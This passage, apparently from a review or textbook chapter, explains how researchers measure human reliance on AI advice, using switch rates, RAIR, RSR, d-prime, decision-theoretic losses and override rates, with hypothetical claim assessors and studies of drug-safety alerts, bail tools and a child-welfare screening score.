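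An RSR of 72% means that participants accepted wrong advice in 28% of the relevant cases. They accepted right advice in only 30%, so they were reluctant to switch whether or not the AI was right. Schemmer and colleagues took the 72% as a sign that people could largely recognise wrong advice, but this general reluctance could also explain it. With highlighting, participants accepted wrong advice in 31% of cases and right advice in 39%. The wider gap suggests that highlighting helped a little, but the published tests compare each rate separately, not the gap between them.

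One measure can also change because people become more or less willing to switch in general. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) tested explanations that showed users similar examples. RAIR was higher with examples than with explanations that listed the features behind a prediction, while RSR was lower with examples than with no explanation. This pattern would appear if people became more willing to accept whatever the AI told them. A paper that reported only the RAIR result could present it as a success.

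Both measures also use only a small part of the data. Of Ana's 100 claims, 18 count toward her RAIR and 12 toward her RSR. In the experiment by He and colleagues, each batch had two questions with misleading advice, so a participant's RSR for that batch was based on at most two answers. Such scores can describe a large group, but they are very weak evidence about any one person.

### Separating sensitivity from readiness to override

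Psychologists built signal detection theory to describe how people decide whether something is present when the evidence is uncertain. It handles the same problem by treating a wrong recommendation as the thing to detect. It gives one number for how well people tell wrong recommendations from correct ones and another for how cautious they are.

Signal detection theory assumes that each recommendation causes the assessor some doubt. Wrong recommendations cause more doubt on average, but some right ones cause more doubt than some wrong ones. The assessor overrides when her doubt passes a threshold, called the criterion (c). Her sensitivity, d′ ("d-prime"), is the difference between her average doubt about wrong recommendations and her average doubt about right ones, measured in standard deviations. The lower her threshold, the more often she overrides, whatever her sensitivity.

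Nobody can observe doubt directly, but two rates are enough to estimate both quantities. The hit rate H is the share of wrong recommendations that she overrides, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of right recommendations that she overrides. Then:

d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F)

c = −½ × [Φ⁻¹(H) + Φ⁻¹(F)]

The function Φ⁻¹ turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve. It gives 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%.

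Ana overrides 9 of the 20 wrong recommendations (45%) and 6 of the 80 right ones (7.5%). These rates fall at −0.13 and −1.44 on the curve, and the difference between them, her d′, is about 1.3. Ben overrides 3 of the 20 wrong recommendations and 12 of the 80 right ones. Both rates are 15%, so his d′ is 0.

The tool is wrong in 3 of the 15 cases Ben overrides, or 20%, the same as its error rate across all his claims. A supervisor looking for the tool's mistakes would therefore do no better checking Ben's overrides than checking 15 of his claims at random. By comparison, the tool is wrong in 9 of the 15 cases Ana overrides.

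Ben started with some useful knowledge. His first answers, like Ana's, differed from the tool's on 12 of its 20 wrong recommendations but on only 18 of its 80 right ones. If he had kept every first answer, his overrides would have had a d′ of about 1.0. He lost this entire advantage by switching to the tool's answer in the wrong cases.

*Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses a version of d′ that isolates this last step. It counts only initial disagreements and treats accepting right advice as a hit and accepting wrong advice as a false alarm. On this measure, Ana's d′ is 1.1 and Ben's is −1.1, because he accepts wrong advice more often than right advice. A supervisor can use the all-cases version to see how well someone's final overrides flag errors, while a trainer can use the disagreements-only version to see how well that person deals with being contradicted. Both are written d′, so papers should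 specify which cases they include.

The criterion matters because catching more errors can lower accuracy. Suppose Ana kept her sensitivity but lowered her threshold until she overrode 70% of the wrong recommendations. Under the model, she would then also reject about 21.5% of the right ones. She would catch 5 more errors but reject about 11 more right recommendations, so her final accuracy would fall from 83% to about 77%. The change would still be worthwhile if accepting a wrong recommendation were more than about 2.2 times as harmful as rejecting a right one. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) accordingly defines over-reliance as a criterion too lenient for the stakes, and reflexive suspicion as one too strict.

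*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compares AI that recommends an answer with AI that helps users examine hypotheses. It finds that the system's design can change people's criterion, meaning how much evidence they require, and that the usual measures, accuracy and agreement, do not reveal this change. Expertise in the subject did not protect people from it.

The usual formula for d′ is limited by its assumption that doubt follows two bell curves of equal width. It also gives no finite value when someone catches every error or none, because Φ⁻¹ is then infinite. A common remedy adds half a case to each count and one to each total, which changes Ana's hit rate from 9/20 to 9.5/21. More importantly, a good tool makes few mistakes, so there are few cases from which to estimate the hit rate. With 20 wrong recommendations, the 95% range for Ana's d′ is about 0.6 to 2.0, and an estimate from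 a single week of her work would be close to useless.

### Three views of appropriate reliance

Researchers broadly agree that people should follow correct advice and reject wrong advice, but they disagree about which cases to score. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance and grouped them by three views. Ten take what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, ten take the appropriateness view of Schemmer and colleagues, and two take a dominance view from Cabitza and colleagues.

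The first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which gives eight combinations. The table shows what each combination is called in each view and how many of Ana's and Ben's claims fall into it.

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance | 8 | 8 |
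| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate | Not counted | Beneficial under-reliance | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance | 6 | 12 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance | 12 | 6 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance | 3 | 9 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance | 9 | 3 |
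| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental under-reliance | 0 | 0 |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate | Not counted | Beneficial reliance | 62 | 62 |

The traditional view doesn't use the first column, so it works where nobody recorded a first answer. It needs only the advice, the final decision and the correct answer. But for yes-or-no decisions, its share of "appropriate" cases equals final accuracy. Ana scores 83% and Ben 71%, and 62 percentage points of each score come from claims on which the tool changed nothing. Someone who followed every recommendation without reading the file would score 80%, more than Ben.

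A rise in this score is therefore weak evidence of better judgment. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode 40.0% of the wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that chance could easily explain, so the paper warns against concluding that the explanations helped people tell correct from incorrect advice.

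The appropriateness view excludes the claims on which Ana and Ben agreed with the tool from the start. This is sensible for studying influence but incomplete for judging oversight. RAIR and RSR both omit the 8 claims on which person and tool made the same mistake, while the all-cases d′ includes them. An insurer that relies on assessors to catch the tool's errors loses money on those claims too.

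The dominance view includes every case and classifies the technology's influence as beneficial or detrimental. Its terms can confuse readers, because "beneficial over-reliance" means switching from a wrong answer to correct advice, which is exactly what a person should do under the other two views.

Researchers often combine measures from several views. Of the 22 studies, 16 reported accuracy, 13 over-reliance, 10 RAIR, 9 RSR, 8 under-reliance, 8 agreement and 8 switching. Under-reliance got less attention than over-reliance, although rejecting good advice can do just as much harm as accepting bad advice. Twenty of the studies recruited novices, so the measures have had little testing on professionals.

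### Reasonable bets that turn out badly

All three views score each decision by how it turned out. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object that people don't know at the time whether the advice is right. Someone who follows a tool that is 90% likely to be correct has made a good decision even if the tool turns out to be wrong, but scoring by outcome counts that decision as over-reliance. They credit Fok and Weld with the distinction between judging reliance by its outcome and judging it by the strategy behind it.

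Suppose that Ana and Ben's 30 disagreements with the tool fall into two groups. In 15 claims the paperwork is complete, and the tool is right about 13 of them. In the other 15 the paperwork has gaps, and the tool is right about only 5. If the assessor can learn nothing else about a claim, the best policy is to follow the tool when the paperwork is complete and keep the first answer when it isn't. This policy gets 13 + 10 = 23 of the 30 right. In hindsight, 2 of the 7 mistakes would be scored as over-reliance and 5 as under-reliance. An assessor who reasoned perfectly would therefore have a RAIR of 72% and an RSR of 83%, and training could not raise one without lowering the other.

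Hindsight scoring can also lead to contradictory conclusions about whether someone relies on a tool too little or too much. Suppose a third assessor, Carla, has the same first answers and tosses a coin at each disagreement. She switches in 9 of the 18 cases where the tool is right and 6 of the 12 where it is wrong, and finishes with 77 correct claims, compared with 74 on her own and 80 for the tool. She seems to rely on the tool too little, because she did worse than it did. But she also seems to rely on it too much, because 14 of her 23 mistakes came from accepting wrong advice and only 9 from rejecting right advice. Guo and colleagues found this conflict in published studies, where teams of people and AI did better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, yet most of their lost performance came from accepting wrong recommendations.

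Their alternative starts with the reliance level, the probability that a person chooses the AI's answer when it differs from their own. This is the switch rate under another name, and Ana, Ben and Carla all have a reliance level of 50%. Guo and colleagues then compare people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and makes the best use of it. The comparison needs four scores:

- The baseline is the better of two fixed policies, always following the AI or never following it. Here it is 80.
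- The benchmark is the ideal decision-maker's score, here 62 + 23 = 85.
- The restricted benchmark is the best score that the ideal decision-maker could reach with the same reliance level as the person under study.
- The behavioural score is the person's own result.

The gap between the baseline and the benchmark is the most that anyone could gain by combining the two sources case by case. In this example it is 5 points, and it serves as the unit for measuring losses:

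reliance loss = (benchmark − restricted benchmark) / (benchmark − baseline)

discrimination loss = (restricted benchmark − behavioural score) / (benchmark − baseline)

Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases. The ideal decision-maker switches in 15 of the 30 disagreements, as Ana, Ben and Carla do, so none of them has any reliance loss. Their discrimination losses are 0.4 for Ana (2 points divided by 5), 1.6 for Carla and 2.8 for Ben. An assessor who always followed the tool would score 80, the best possible result for someone who always switches, so she would have a reliance loss of 1 and no discrimination loss.

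This resolves the puzzle about Carla, who relies on the tool the right amount but in the wrong cases. Relying the wrong amount and relying in the wrong cases also call for different remedies. Ben needs to learn that gaps in the paperwork are a warning sign. Telling him that the tool is 80% accurate might change how often he switches, but that isn't his problem.

Measuring the loss in points also stops small deviations from looking serious. If a person and an AI were both no better than guesswork, every level of reliance would produce the same poor score, so criticising anyone for departing from the ideal level would make no sense.

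Guo and colleagues reanalysed three published experiments. In one, Bansal and colleagues had people answer law-school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations did not clearly improve performance, and Bansal and colleagues suspected over-reliance. The reanalysis confirmed that participants followed the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this lowered their performance very little. Nearly all of their loss was discrimination loss. In another experiment, Lai and Tan's study of hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained almost nothing from their answers. Researchers can't learn much from an experiment like that about how people and AI complement each other.

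The framework depends heavily on the benchmark, which depends on what a person could have known. The paperwork example has one clue with two values, but real cases often involve whole documents, each unique, so researchers can't count how often the AI was right about documents of exactly that kind. In their main analysis, Guo and colleagues treat the observed data as the complete truth. When every document is unique, this means the ideal decision-maker effectively knows every answer in advance, so the benchmark again relies on hindsight.

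Under that assumption, the benchmark for Ana and Ben would be 92, because an all-knowing assessor would settle all 30 disagreements correctly. That assessor would switch in 18 of them, so Ana and Ben would each have a reliance loss of 0.25 for switching in only 15. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that this version gives an upper limit. They also ran a more conservative version, which groups similar cases and finds the best policy for each group, and its results supported their conclusions. Anyone who applies the method elsewhere should report both versions.

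### What a first answer adds, and what asking for it changes

Calculating the switch rate, RAIR, RSR or the losses of Guo and colleagues requires knowing what the person would have decided without the AI. If Ana and Ben had seen the recommendation from the start, their records would show 85% agreement, but not that 70 of the 85 matching decisions were coincidence and 15 were due to the AI's influence.

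Most researchers in this area therefore ask participants for a first answer before showing them the advice. In Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 of the 22 studies did so in at least one experiment. In Vereschak and colleagues' wider review, most studies did not. The reviews differ partly because Raees and Papangelis included only studies with objective measures of appropriate reliance, and many of those measures require a first answer.

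But people who must first commit to an answer may treat the advice differently, because they have already thought about the case and may not want to back down. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) compared three remedies for over-reliance: asking for a first answer, making people wait for the advice, and showing the advice only on demand. They called these "cognitive forcing functions" because the designs push people to think. Each participant answered 26 questions in two blocks, with a different design in each block and wrong AI predictions on six questions. According to He and colleagues, these designs reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did.

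Deciding before seeing the AI's advice may reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance. *Decoding AI's Nudge* (2024) cites this experiment and a later one by Fogliato and colleagues for that possibility, and *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) describes cognitive forcing functions in general as having this drawback. In signal detection terms, people would be lowering their threshold for overriding advice without getting better at spotting errors.

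An earlier experiment by Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021) fits that account fairly well. Participants predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested, and either saw an algorithm's assessment immediately or gave their own first. The researchers found no clear difference between the groups in accuracy or in either type of error. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that the group that answered first had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss. Answering first seems to have brought people closer to the right amount of reliance, without helping them recognise when to rely on the algorithm.

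Time pressure may also matter. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) compared advice given before people answered with advice given afterwards. When participants had plenty of time, the order made no clear difference to over-reliance, speed or accuracy. Under time pressure, those who saw the advice first were faster and over-relied more, but their accuracy was similar. In a 2026 experiment by Spillner and colleagues, however, asking for a first answer raised over-reliance.

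Asking people for their own answer before showing them the AI's advice has an effect in some settings but not in others, and the direction of the effect isn't settled. Final accuracy often stays about the same, so studies that ask first can still give a reasonable idea of how well people perform with an AI. Their RAIR and RSR values may be less reliable for predicting over-reliance in an office where the recommendation is on the screen from the start.

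Researchers can sometimes infer the influence of advice without asking each person for a first answer. The simplest way is to compare people who had the AI with a control group who didn't, as *Beyond AI advice* does for some of its data. Suppose that, on claims where the tool is right, a control group is right 77.5% of the time and assessors who see the tool's advice are right 92.5% of the time. Accuracy could have risen by 22.5 points, and the advice raised it by 15. Dividing 15 by 22.5 gives 67%, which is Ana's RAIR.

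Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *AI-Assisted Decision-making*, developed a more detailed version that works for individuals. Sixty participants sorted blurred images into 16 categories such as dog, chair and aeroplane. They alternated between 48 images with AI advice and 16 without it. From the unaided answers, a statistical model estimated each person's ability and each image's difficulty, and so the chance that a given person would have recognised a given image alone. The rest follows from a short formula. When the AI is right:

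chance of a correct final answer = θ + (1 − θ) × α

Here θ is the chance that the person would have been right without the AI, and α is the chance that they switch when they disagree with it. Someone with a θ of 60% who gets 84% right with correct advice must have an α of 0.24 / 0.40, or 60%. A similar formula covers cases where the AI is wrong. In the model, α can also vary with how confident the person and the AI are.

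To check the method, Tejeda and colleagues had 75 other people answer each image before seeing the AI's advice, so that their switching could be observed directly. The inferred and observed patterns were similar, with people in both groups switching more when they were unsure, when the AI was confident and when they were working with a more accurate AI. The two groups were also similarly accurate. With the study's three AI systems, people who saw the advice immediately scored 57%, 62% and 68%, and people who answered first scored 56%, 61% and 65%.

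The participants had advantages that many workers lack. They sorted everyday objects, which most people recognise well, and they learned the correct answer after every image. The method also requires answers given without the tool, so an employer would have to switch the tool off for some cases.

The model's riskiest assumption is that people think just as hard when they can see the AI's answer. Suppose the person with a θ of 60% makes less effort when advice is available, and with that effort would recognise only 40% of the images on their own. To reach 84% with advice, they must switch in 0.44 / 0.60 of their disagreements, or 73%. The estimate of θ would still be 60%, and the model would underestimate reliance most for people who had stopped examining the images themselves.

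## Override rates: whether a recommendation is followed at work

The override rate is the share of an AI's recommendations or alerts that the person in charge rejects or changes. Managers can calculate it for thousands of real decisions by experienced staff, even though workplace records usually contain only the AI's recommendation and the person's decision. But rates from different workplaces are hard to compare because workplaces define overrides differently and divide by different totals.

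### Four settings and their denominators

In this table, the hospital figures are real and the others are hypothetical.

| Setting | What counts as an override | Example | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug-safety alert | The doctor confirms a prescription despite a warning | 92,272 orders trigger 7,098 alerts, and doctors dismiss 92% of the alerts | 92% of alerts, or 7% of orders |
| Pretrial risk recommendation | The judge detains someone the tool would release, or releases someone it would detain | A judge detains 80 of 800 people recommended for release and releases 100 of 200 recommended for detention | 18% of all recommendations, 10% of those for release, or 50% of those for detention |
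| Hiring test | The manager hires a lower scorer while a higher scorer is available | Four of ten applicants have the top score, and the manager fills three jobs with two of them and one lower scorer | 33% of hires, or 20% of applicants |
| Suggested price or order | The manager changes the figure | A manager changes 400 of 1,000 suggested quantities, 150 of them by more than 10% | 40% counting any change, or 15% counting large ones |

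Hospital software checks each prescription against a database of doses, allergies and drug interactions, and displays an alert if it finds a problem. Van der Sijs (2009), in *Drug Safety Alerting in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, describes overriding as confirming the order despite the alert. The hospital figures in the table come from *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*. The reasons doctors gave most often for overriding were that they would monitor the patient or adjust the dose, as the alert recommended, so the 92% override rate includes doctors who said they would follow the advice.

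In bail cases, the two directions of override have very different consequences. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied judges who saw an algorithm's recommendation to release or detain each defendant. The hypothetical judge in the table frees half the people the tool would detain, which would be hard to guess from her overall override rate of 18%. The overall rate also depends on the mix of recommendations. If the tool recommended detention for 400 people instead of 200, and she overrode each type of recommendation at the same rate as before, her overall rate would rise to 26%.

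A hiring test produces scores, so identifying an override requires comparing the person hired with the other applicants who were still available. If a top scorer had already taken another job, hiring the next person down the list was not an override.

For prices and orders, the analyst must decide how large a change has to be to count as an override. A shop manager who raises a suggested order from 500 to 504 to fill a crate and one who cuts it to 50 have both changed the suggestion. Reporting the size of each change helps, but it doesn't give the weight of advice, because nobody recorded the quantity the manager had in mind before seeing the suggestion.

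Many systems also make some overrides harder than others. Van der Sijs describes a hospital system in which doctors could never override a penicillin allergy alert. Other systems require a password or a reason when the danger is serious, and some let doctors dismiss the warning with a click. Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues (2015), in *Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides*, studied a system at a Japanese university hospital that required a password for overrides.

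A system can make recommendations harder to override in one direction only. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. The software labelled the highest-risk cases "mandatory". Workers needed a supervisor's approval to close one of these cases without an investigation, but not to investigate a low-scoring case. The records in a system like this show only the overrides that took effect, so if a supervisor refuses a worker's request to close a case, the worker appears to have accepted the recommendation.

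### What the rate is made of

For yes-or-no decisions, a person can end up overriding the tool in two ways. They may disagree with it from the start and hold out, or agree with it at first and then depart from it. The rate is therefore:

override rate = (chance of first disagreeing × chance of holding out) + (chance of first agreeing × chance of then departing)

Ana and Ben, the assessors in the earlier example, first disagreed with their tool on 30% of claims, kept their own answer on half of those, and never overrode the tool when they had first agreed with it. Their override rate was 0.30 × 0.50 + 0.70 × 0, or 15%. The 0.50 is 1 minus the switch rate, and is the part that reflects how people respond to being contradicted. The last term, which covers overrides after initial agreement, is normally small but needn't be zero. An assessor might agree that a claim looks suspicious, see that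 the tool flagged it because of a mistyped postcode, and decide to pay after all.

The other parts of the formula can change the override rate a lot even when people treat the tool's advice the same way. Suppose a team of assessors never changes an answer because of the tool. Their chance of holding out is 100%, so their override rate equals how often they disagree with the tool, say 30%. The developers then retrain the tool on the team's past decisions, and disagreement drops to 10%. Acceptance rises from 70% to 90%, although the tool still has not influenced any decisions.

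Override rates can also fall because workers learn from the tool, as the students estimating distances between capitals learned from their advice. An assessor whose own judgments have moved closer to the tool's will disagree with it less often and so override it less. The lower rate then does reflect the tool's influence, but on her first answers, which the workplace doesn't record.

Two people with the same override rate can also differ in how often they follow recommendations they disagree with. An assessor who disagrees with the recommendation on 30% of claims but follows it anyway on half of those has an override rate of 15%, and so does a colleague who disagrees on 15% of claims and overrides the recommendation every time.

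A low override rate is particularly hard to interpret when the tool is accurate. Suppose the tool is wrong in 20 of every 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations. A perfect overseer would override only those 20, for a rate of 2%. An inattentive overseer who overrode 20 at random would have the same rate but would catch, on average, only 0.4 of the 20 errors. Small samples are even harder to interpret, because if the tool's errors are independent, a batch of 100 recommendations has a 13% chance of containing none, and a perfect overseer would then override nothing.

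Someone who knows the tool's error rate can use the override rate to calculate a minimum for the overseer's mistakes. If the tool is wrong 2% of the time and the overseer overrides 0.5% of its recommendations, then in at least 1.5% of all decisions the overseer accepted a wrong recommendation, however well they chose which ones to override. If the override rate is 10%, the overseer rejected correct advice in at least 8% of all decisions. The true figures may be higher. When the override rate is close to the error rate, both minimums are close to zero and are of little use to a manager.

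### Acting on the alarm and relaxing in the silence

The formula assumes that the tool makes a recommendation in every case. Many systems produce an alert only when they detect a problem, and people respond to the absence of an alert as well as to alerts. Meyer (2004), in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, calls acting on an alarm "compliance" and not taking precautions when there is no alarm "reliance". Because most researchers use "reliance" for the whole subject, "response to alarms" and "response to silence" are clearer terms. Yamani (2025), in *The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust*, illustrates both with a smoke detector. People leave the building when it sounds and stay when it doesn't.

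In principle, false alarms should make people slower to act on an alarm, and missed dangers should make them more watchful when the alarm is silent. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether these two responses are separate. They had 32 students use a joystick to keep a drifting ball on target while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge. The students had to press a key when the gauge left its safe range, which happened in 40 of the 80 main trials.

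One group of students had no alarm and another had a perfect one. A third group's alarm sounded for all 40 failures but also in 32 of the 40 normal trials. The fourth group's alarm never sounded in a normal trial but sounded for only 8 of the 40 failures. The students knew which kind of mistake to expect.

The alarm that missed failures changed only how students responded to its silence. When it did sound, they reacted in about 0.4 seconds, as fast as students with the perfect alarm, but they steered worse than that group because they had to keep checking the gauge. The alarm that gave false alarms changed how students responded to both sound and silence. They took about 1.7 seconds to react to a real failure. In trials when the alarm was silent, they also steered worse than the perfect-alarm group, apparently because they kept looking at the gauge, even though this alarm never missed a failure.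 The groups were small, with about eight students each.

The results also show how much an override rate can leave out. Students with the miss-prone alarm acted on every correct alarm, so their override rate was 0%, and they would seem completely obedient if judged only by their responses to alarms. But they disagreed with the alarm's silence in 95% of the trials where it missed a failure, which means they found nearly all of the system's mistakes themselves.

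Dixon and colleagues suggested that false alarms might do more damage than misses because people notice them more easily. Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, made the two kinds of error equally noticeable in a simulated drone task with 68 participants. People acted on alarms more often when the system tended to miss dangers, and accepted its silence more often when it tended to give false alarms. Their stated trust fell by similar amounts in both cases. Yamani reports that trust helped explain how errors affected responses to alarms, but not responses to silence. So neither an override rate nor a trust survey is a good measure of what people do when the system is silent.

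This matters in hospitals because their software also misses dangerous prescriptions. Van der Sijs cites a test in which pharmacy software products detected between 44% and 88% of 16 clinically important drug interactions. A doctor using the weakest product would see no warning for more than half of them. If she took the lack of a warning to mean that a prescription was safe, she could make a serious error without overriding an alert.

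To measure how people respond when a system raises no alert, somebody has to examine cases it didn't flag. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) proposes a way to do this for security analysts who get more AI-generated alerts than they can read. The software would handle some alerts without showing them to the analyst, record each one for later audit, and regularly send a sample of these hidden cases for human review. The proposal is untested, but the sampling would give an employer information that override counts can't provide.

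Tools that issue a recommendation for every case present less of a problem, because "release" or "pay at once" works much like silence, but the record shows whether the person followed it. The two kinds of recommendation still need separate override rates, since an assessor might check every recommendation to investigate but accept every recommendation to pay without checking.

### What the drug-alert studies found

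Most of the medical evidence on overrides comes from studies of drug alerts. In *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry*, van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006) found 17 papers on the subject, nine of which gave figures. Doctors overrode 49% to 96% of alerts, except for warnings about serious overdoses. In one hospital, they overrode 27% of high-level overdose warnings, 53% of low-level overdose warnings and 93% of low-level interaction warnings.

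These high override rates are less alarming because many of the alerts were wrong. In two studies in the review, 36% to 39% of alerts were false positives, meaning the warning didn't apply to the patient. In one of these studies, reviewers also looked at valid alerts that doctors had overridden, and agreed with the doctor in 96% of cases. Even when an alert is valid, the drug may be worth its risks if there is no good alternative and the doctor can watch for side effects.

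The review lists three studies with override rates of 57%, 80% and 90%, in which adverse events followed 2.3%, 6% and 2.5% of the overridden alerts. The share of overrides followed by harm did not rise consistently with the override rate, though three studies of different kinds of alert can't establish much.

Nanji, Seger and colleagues (2018) examined alerts over three years at one large teaching hospital, where clinicians overrode nearly 340,000 of them, or 73%. Reviewers judged about 60% of the overrides appropriate, but the figure depended heavily on the type of alert:

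| Type of alert | Overrides that reviewers judged appropriate |
|---|---|
| Duplicate drug | 98% |
| Patient allergy | 96.5% |
| Substitute from the hospital's approved drug list | 82.5% |
| Change of drug because of the patient's age | 26.4% |
| Change of drug because of the patient's kidney function | 2.2% |

*Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (AHRQ PSNet, 2019), a note on this research from a US government patient-safety site, cautions that the hospital used an older system it had built itself, so newer commercial systems may give different results.

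An earlier study of outpatients by Nanji's group shows even more clearly that an override rate doesn't measure whether doctors were right to override. Doctors overrode 78% of the kidney-related recommendations and 77% of the allergy alerts, but reviewers judged only 12% of the kidney overrides appropriate, compared with 92% of the allergy overrides.

The gap between the two studies also depends on whether we count all overrides or only those that reviewers thought inappropriate. Across all types of alert, doctors overrode 73% in the hospital and 53% in the outpatient clinics, a gap of about 20 percentage points. If we multiply each rate by the share of overrides thought inappropriate, doctors wrongly dismissed about 29% of all alerts in the hospital and 25% in the clinics, which reduces the gap to about 5 points. The 25% is a rough estimate because reviewers judged only a sample of 600 outpatient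 overrides.

Other reviews also found many overrides appropriate. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 496 overrides of interaction alerts in primary care, and reviewers judged 68% of them appropriate. An AHRQ PSNet summary of research on allergy alerts gives override rates of 81% for hospital patients and 77% for outpatients, with more than 96% of the overrides appropriate.

Chart reviews generally start from the alerts that doctors overrode. To know how well doctors separate good alerts from bad ones, reviewers would also have to examine the alerts that doctors accepted. Van der Sijs points out that cancelling an order because of an alert can be a medication error. For example, a patient who goes without a useful drug because of a mistaken allergy warning does not appear in a list of inappropriate overrides. Charts may also leave out something the patient told the doctor, or contain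 a tidy reason that the doctor entered afterwards.

These findings apply only in part to newer AI tools. Most of the alerts came from fixed rules in a drug database and interrupted doctors who had already chosen a treatment. A statistical model that scores every case gives people different information, and doctors who habitually click past pop-ups may not treat its scores the same way.

### When the displayed score was wrong

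The Allegheny County software was a model of that kind. It used government records to estimate the risk that a child would need to leave home or that someone would report the family again, and gave each call a score from 1 to 20. After the county introduced it in August 2016, staff discovered that a fault had caused some scores to be calculated from wrong values. For example, database queries sometimes returned zero for events that had happened. Most displayed scores were right or nearly right, but some were far off.

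The fault let De-Arteaga and colleagues observe how experienced workers responded to errors that researchers would not have been allowed to create on ethical grounds. They analysed 11,802 calls from before and after the tool was introduced, and recalculated the score that the worker should have seen for each call.

The workers did pay attention to the tool. They investigated about 45% of calls before and after it was introduced, probably because the agency had staff for only that many, but they chose different calls. Among calls whose correct score would have earned the "mandatory" label, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

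The workers and their supervisors overrode the screen's mandatory label more often when it was wrong, but they still followed most of the mistaken labels. They investigated 66% of all the cases labelled mandatory and 57% of those labelled mandatory by mistake, so their override rate was 34% overall and 43% where the label was wrong. The 34% includes the mistaken labels, so the rate for correct labels must have been lower, and the gap between correct and mistaken labels wider than 9 percentage points.

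Workers did better when the score was too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated nearly 60% of those that should have scored higher, compared with about 30% of the others. Among the investigated calls in that range, social workers offered services in more than half of the underestimated cases and 15% of the others, which supports the workers' decisions.

De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that people can identify some cases in which a machine is wrong and override it. The evidence supports this, although "identify" may overstate what the workers did. They had learned the job without a score, and they could still hear the call and look up the family's real history, which the fault hadn't affected. A worker who judged each call on its merits would disagree with the score more often when it was wrong, even without suspecting a fault. In the formula above,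 that would be a higher chance of first disagreeing. The county had no record of first answers, so its data can't show whether this explains the result.

De-Arteaga and colleagues counted a displayed score as wrong if it differed from what the same model would have produced from correct inputs. A correctly calculated score can still be wrong about a child. Workers who start the job today may never learn to read the raw records without a score beside them, so they might not do as well as the workers in the study.

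### Whether an override shows distrust

Workers can override a recommendation for reasons other than distrust, and they can accept one without deferring to it. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that many studies equate adherence to a tool with trust in it, and they reject this for child welfare. The score estimates long-term risk, but a worker must also consider what the caller said, whether someone has just visited the family and how many investigators are free. She may believe a score of 19 and still close the case because a colleague visited the house last week.

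People sometimes override a tool without distrusting it, and the best-documented reason is private information, meaning facts that they have and the tool lacks. In the research on allergy alerts, doctors often had a good reason to override: the patient had taken the drug before without trouble. *Overrides of medication alerts in ambulatory care* similarly reports that if a patient had already received the drug, the odds of the doctor accepting an interaction alert were only 3% of the odds for a new drug. Part of that difference could be habit, since renewing an old prescription takes little thought. People can also be wrong about the value of what they know. Angelova and colleagues found that 90% of bail judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

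Alert fatigue leads doctors to override warnings with hardly any thought. While Van der Sijs was in charge of introducing prescribing software at a Dutch hospital, doctors began complaining about useless warnings and admitted that they often dismissed them unread. In a British survey she cites, 22% of general practitioners said they had overridden drug interaction alerts without checking them. At another hospital, the override rate for alerts about definite allergies rose from about half to about three quarters in five years. Dismissing an alert unread may reflect distrust of the alerts as a whole, but it doesn't show that the doctor disagreed with that particular alert.

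More information can also lead to more overrides. When van der Sijs added the seriousness of each interaction to the alert text, doctors were better informed and overrode more alerts. A hospital that judged the change by its override rate would have considered it a failure.

Acceptance is just as ambiguous, partly because of defaults. If the recommended price is already in the box, accepting it takes one click and changing it takes several. Ibrahim and colleagues list saving time and reducing workload among the reasons people follow a system's advice, and people can do so for either reason without believing the advice is right. With drug alerts, overriding is often easier, since the order is already complete and dismissing the warning is the quickest way to finish. A tired doctor could therefore have a high override rate on one screen and a low one on the next. In Allegheny County, the higher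 share of investigations among high-risk cases may reflect the information in the score, the trouble of finding a supervisor, or both.

Fear of blame can make people follow a recommendation whatever they think of it. Albright (2025) studied bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges already had the algorithm's predictions before the state added explicit recommendations. A recommendation to be lenient raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases, so judges were responding to more than the predictions. Albright's explanation is that judges take less of the blame for a rearrest if they released the person on the tool's recommendation, and more if they went against it.

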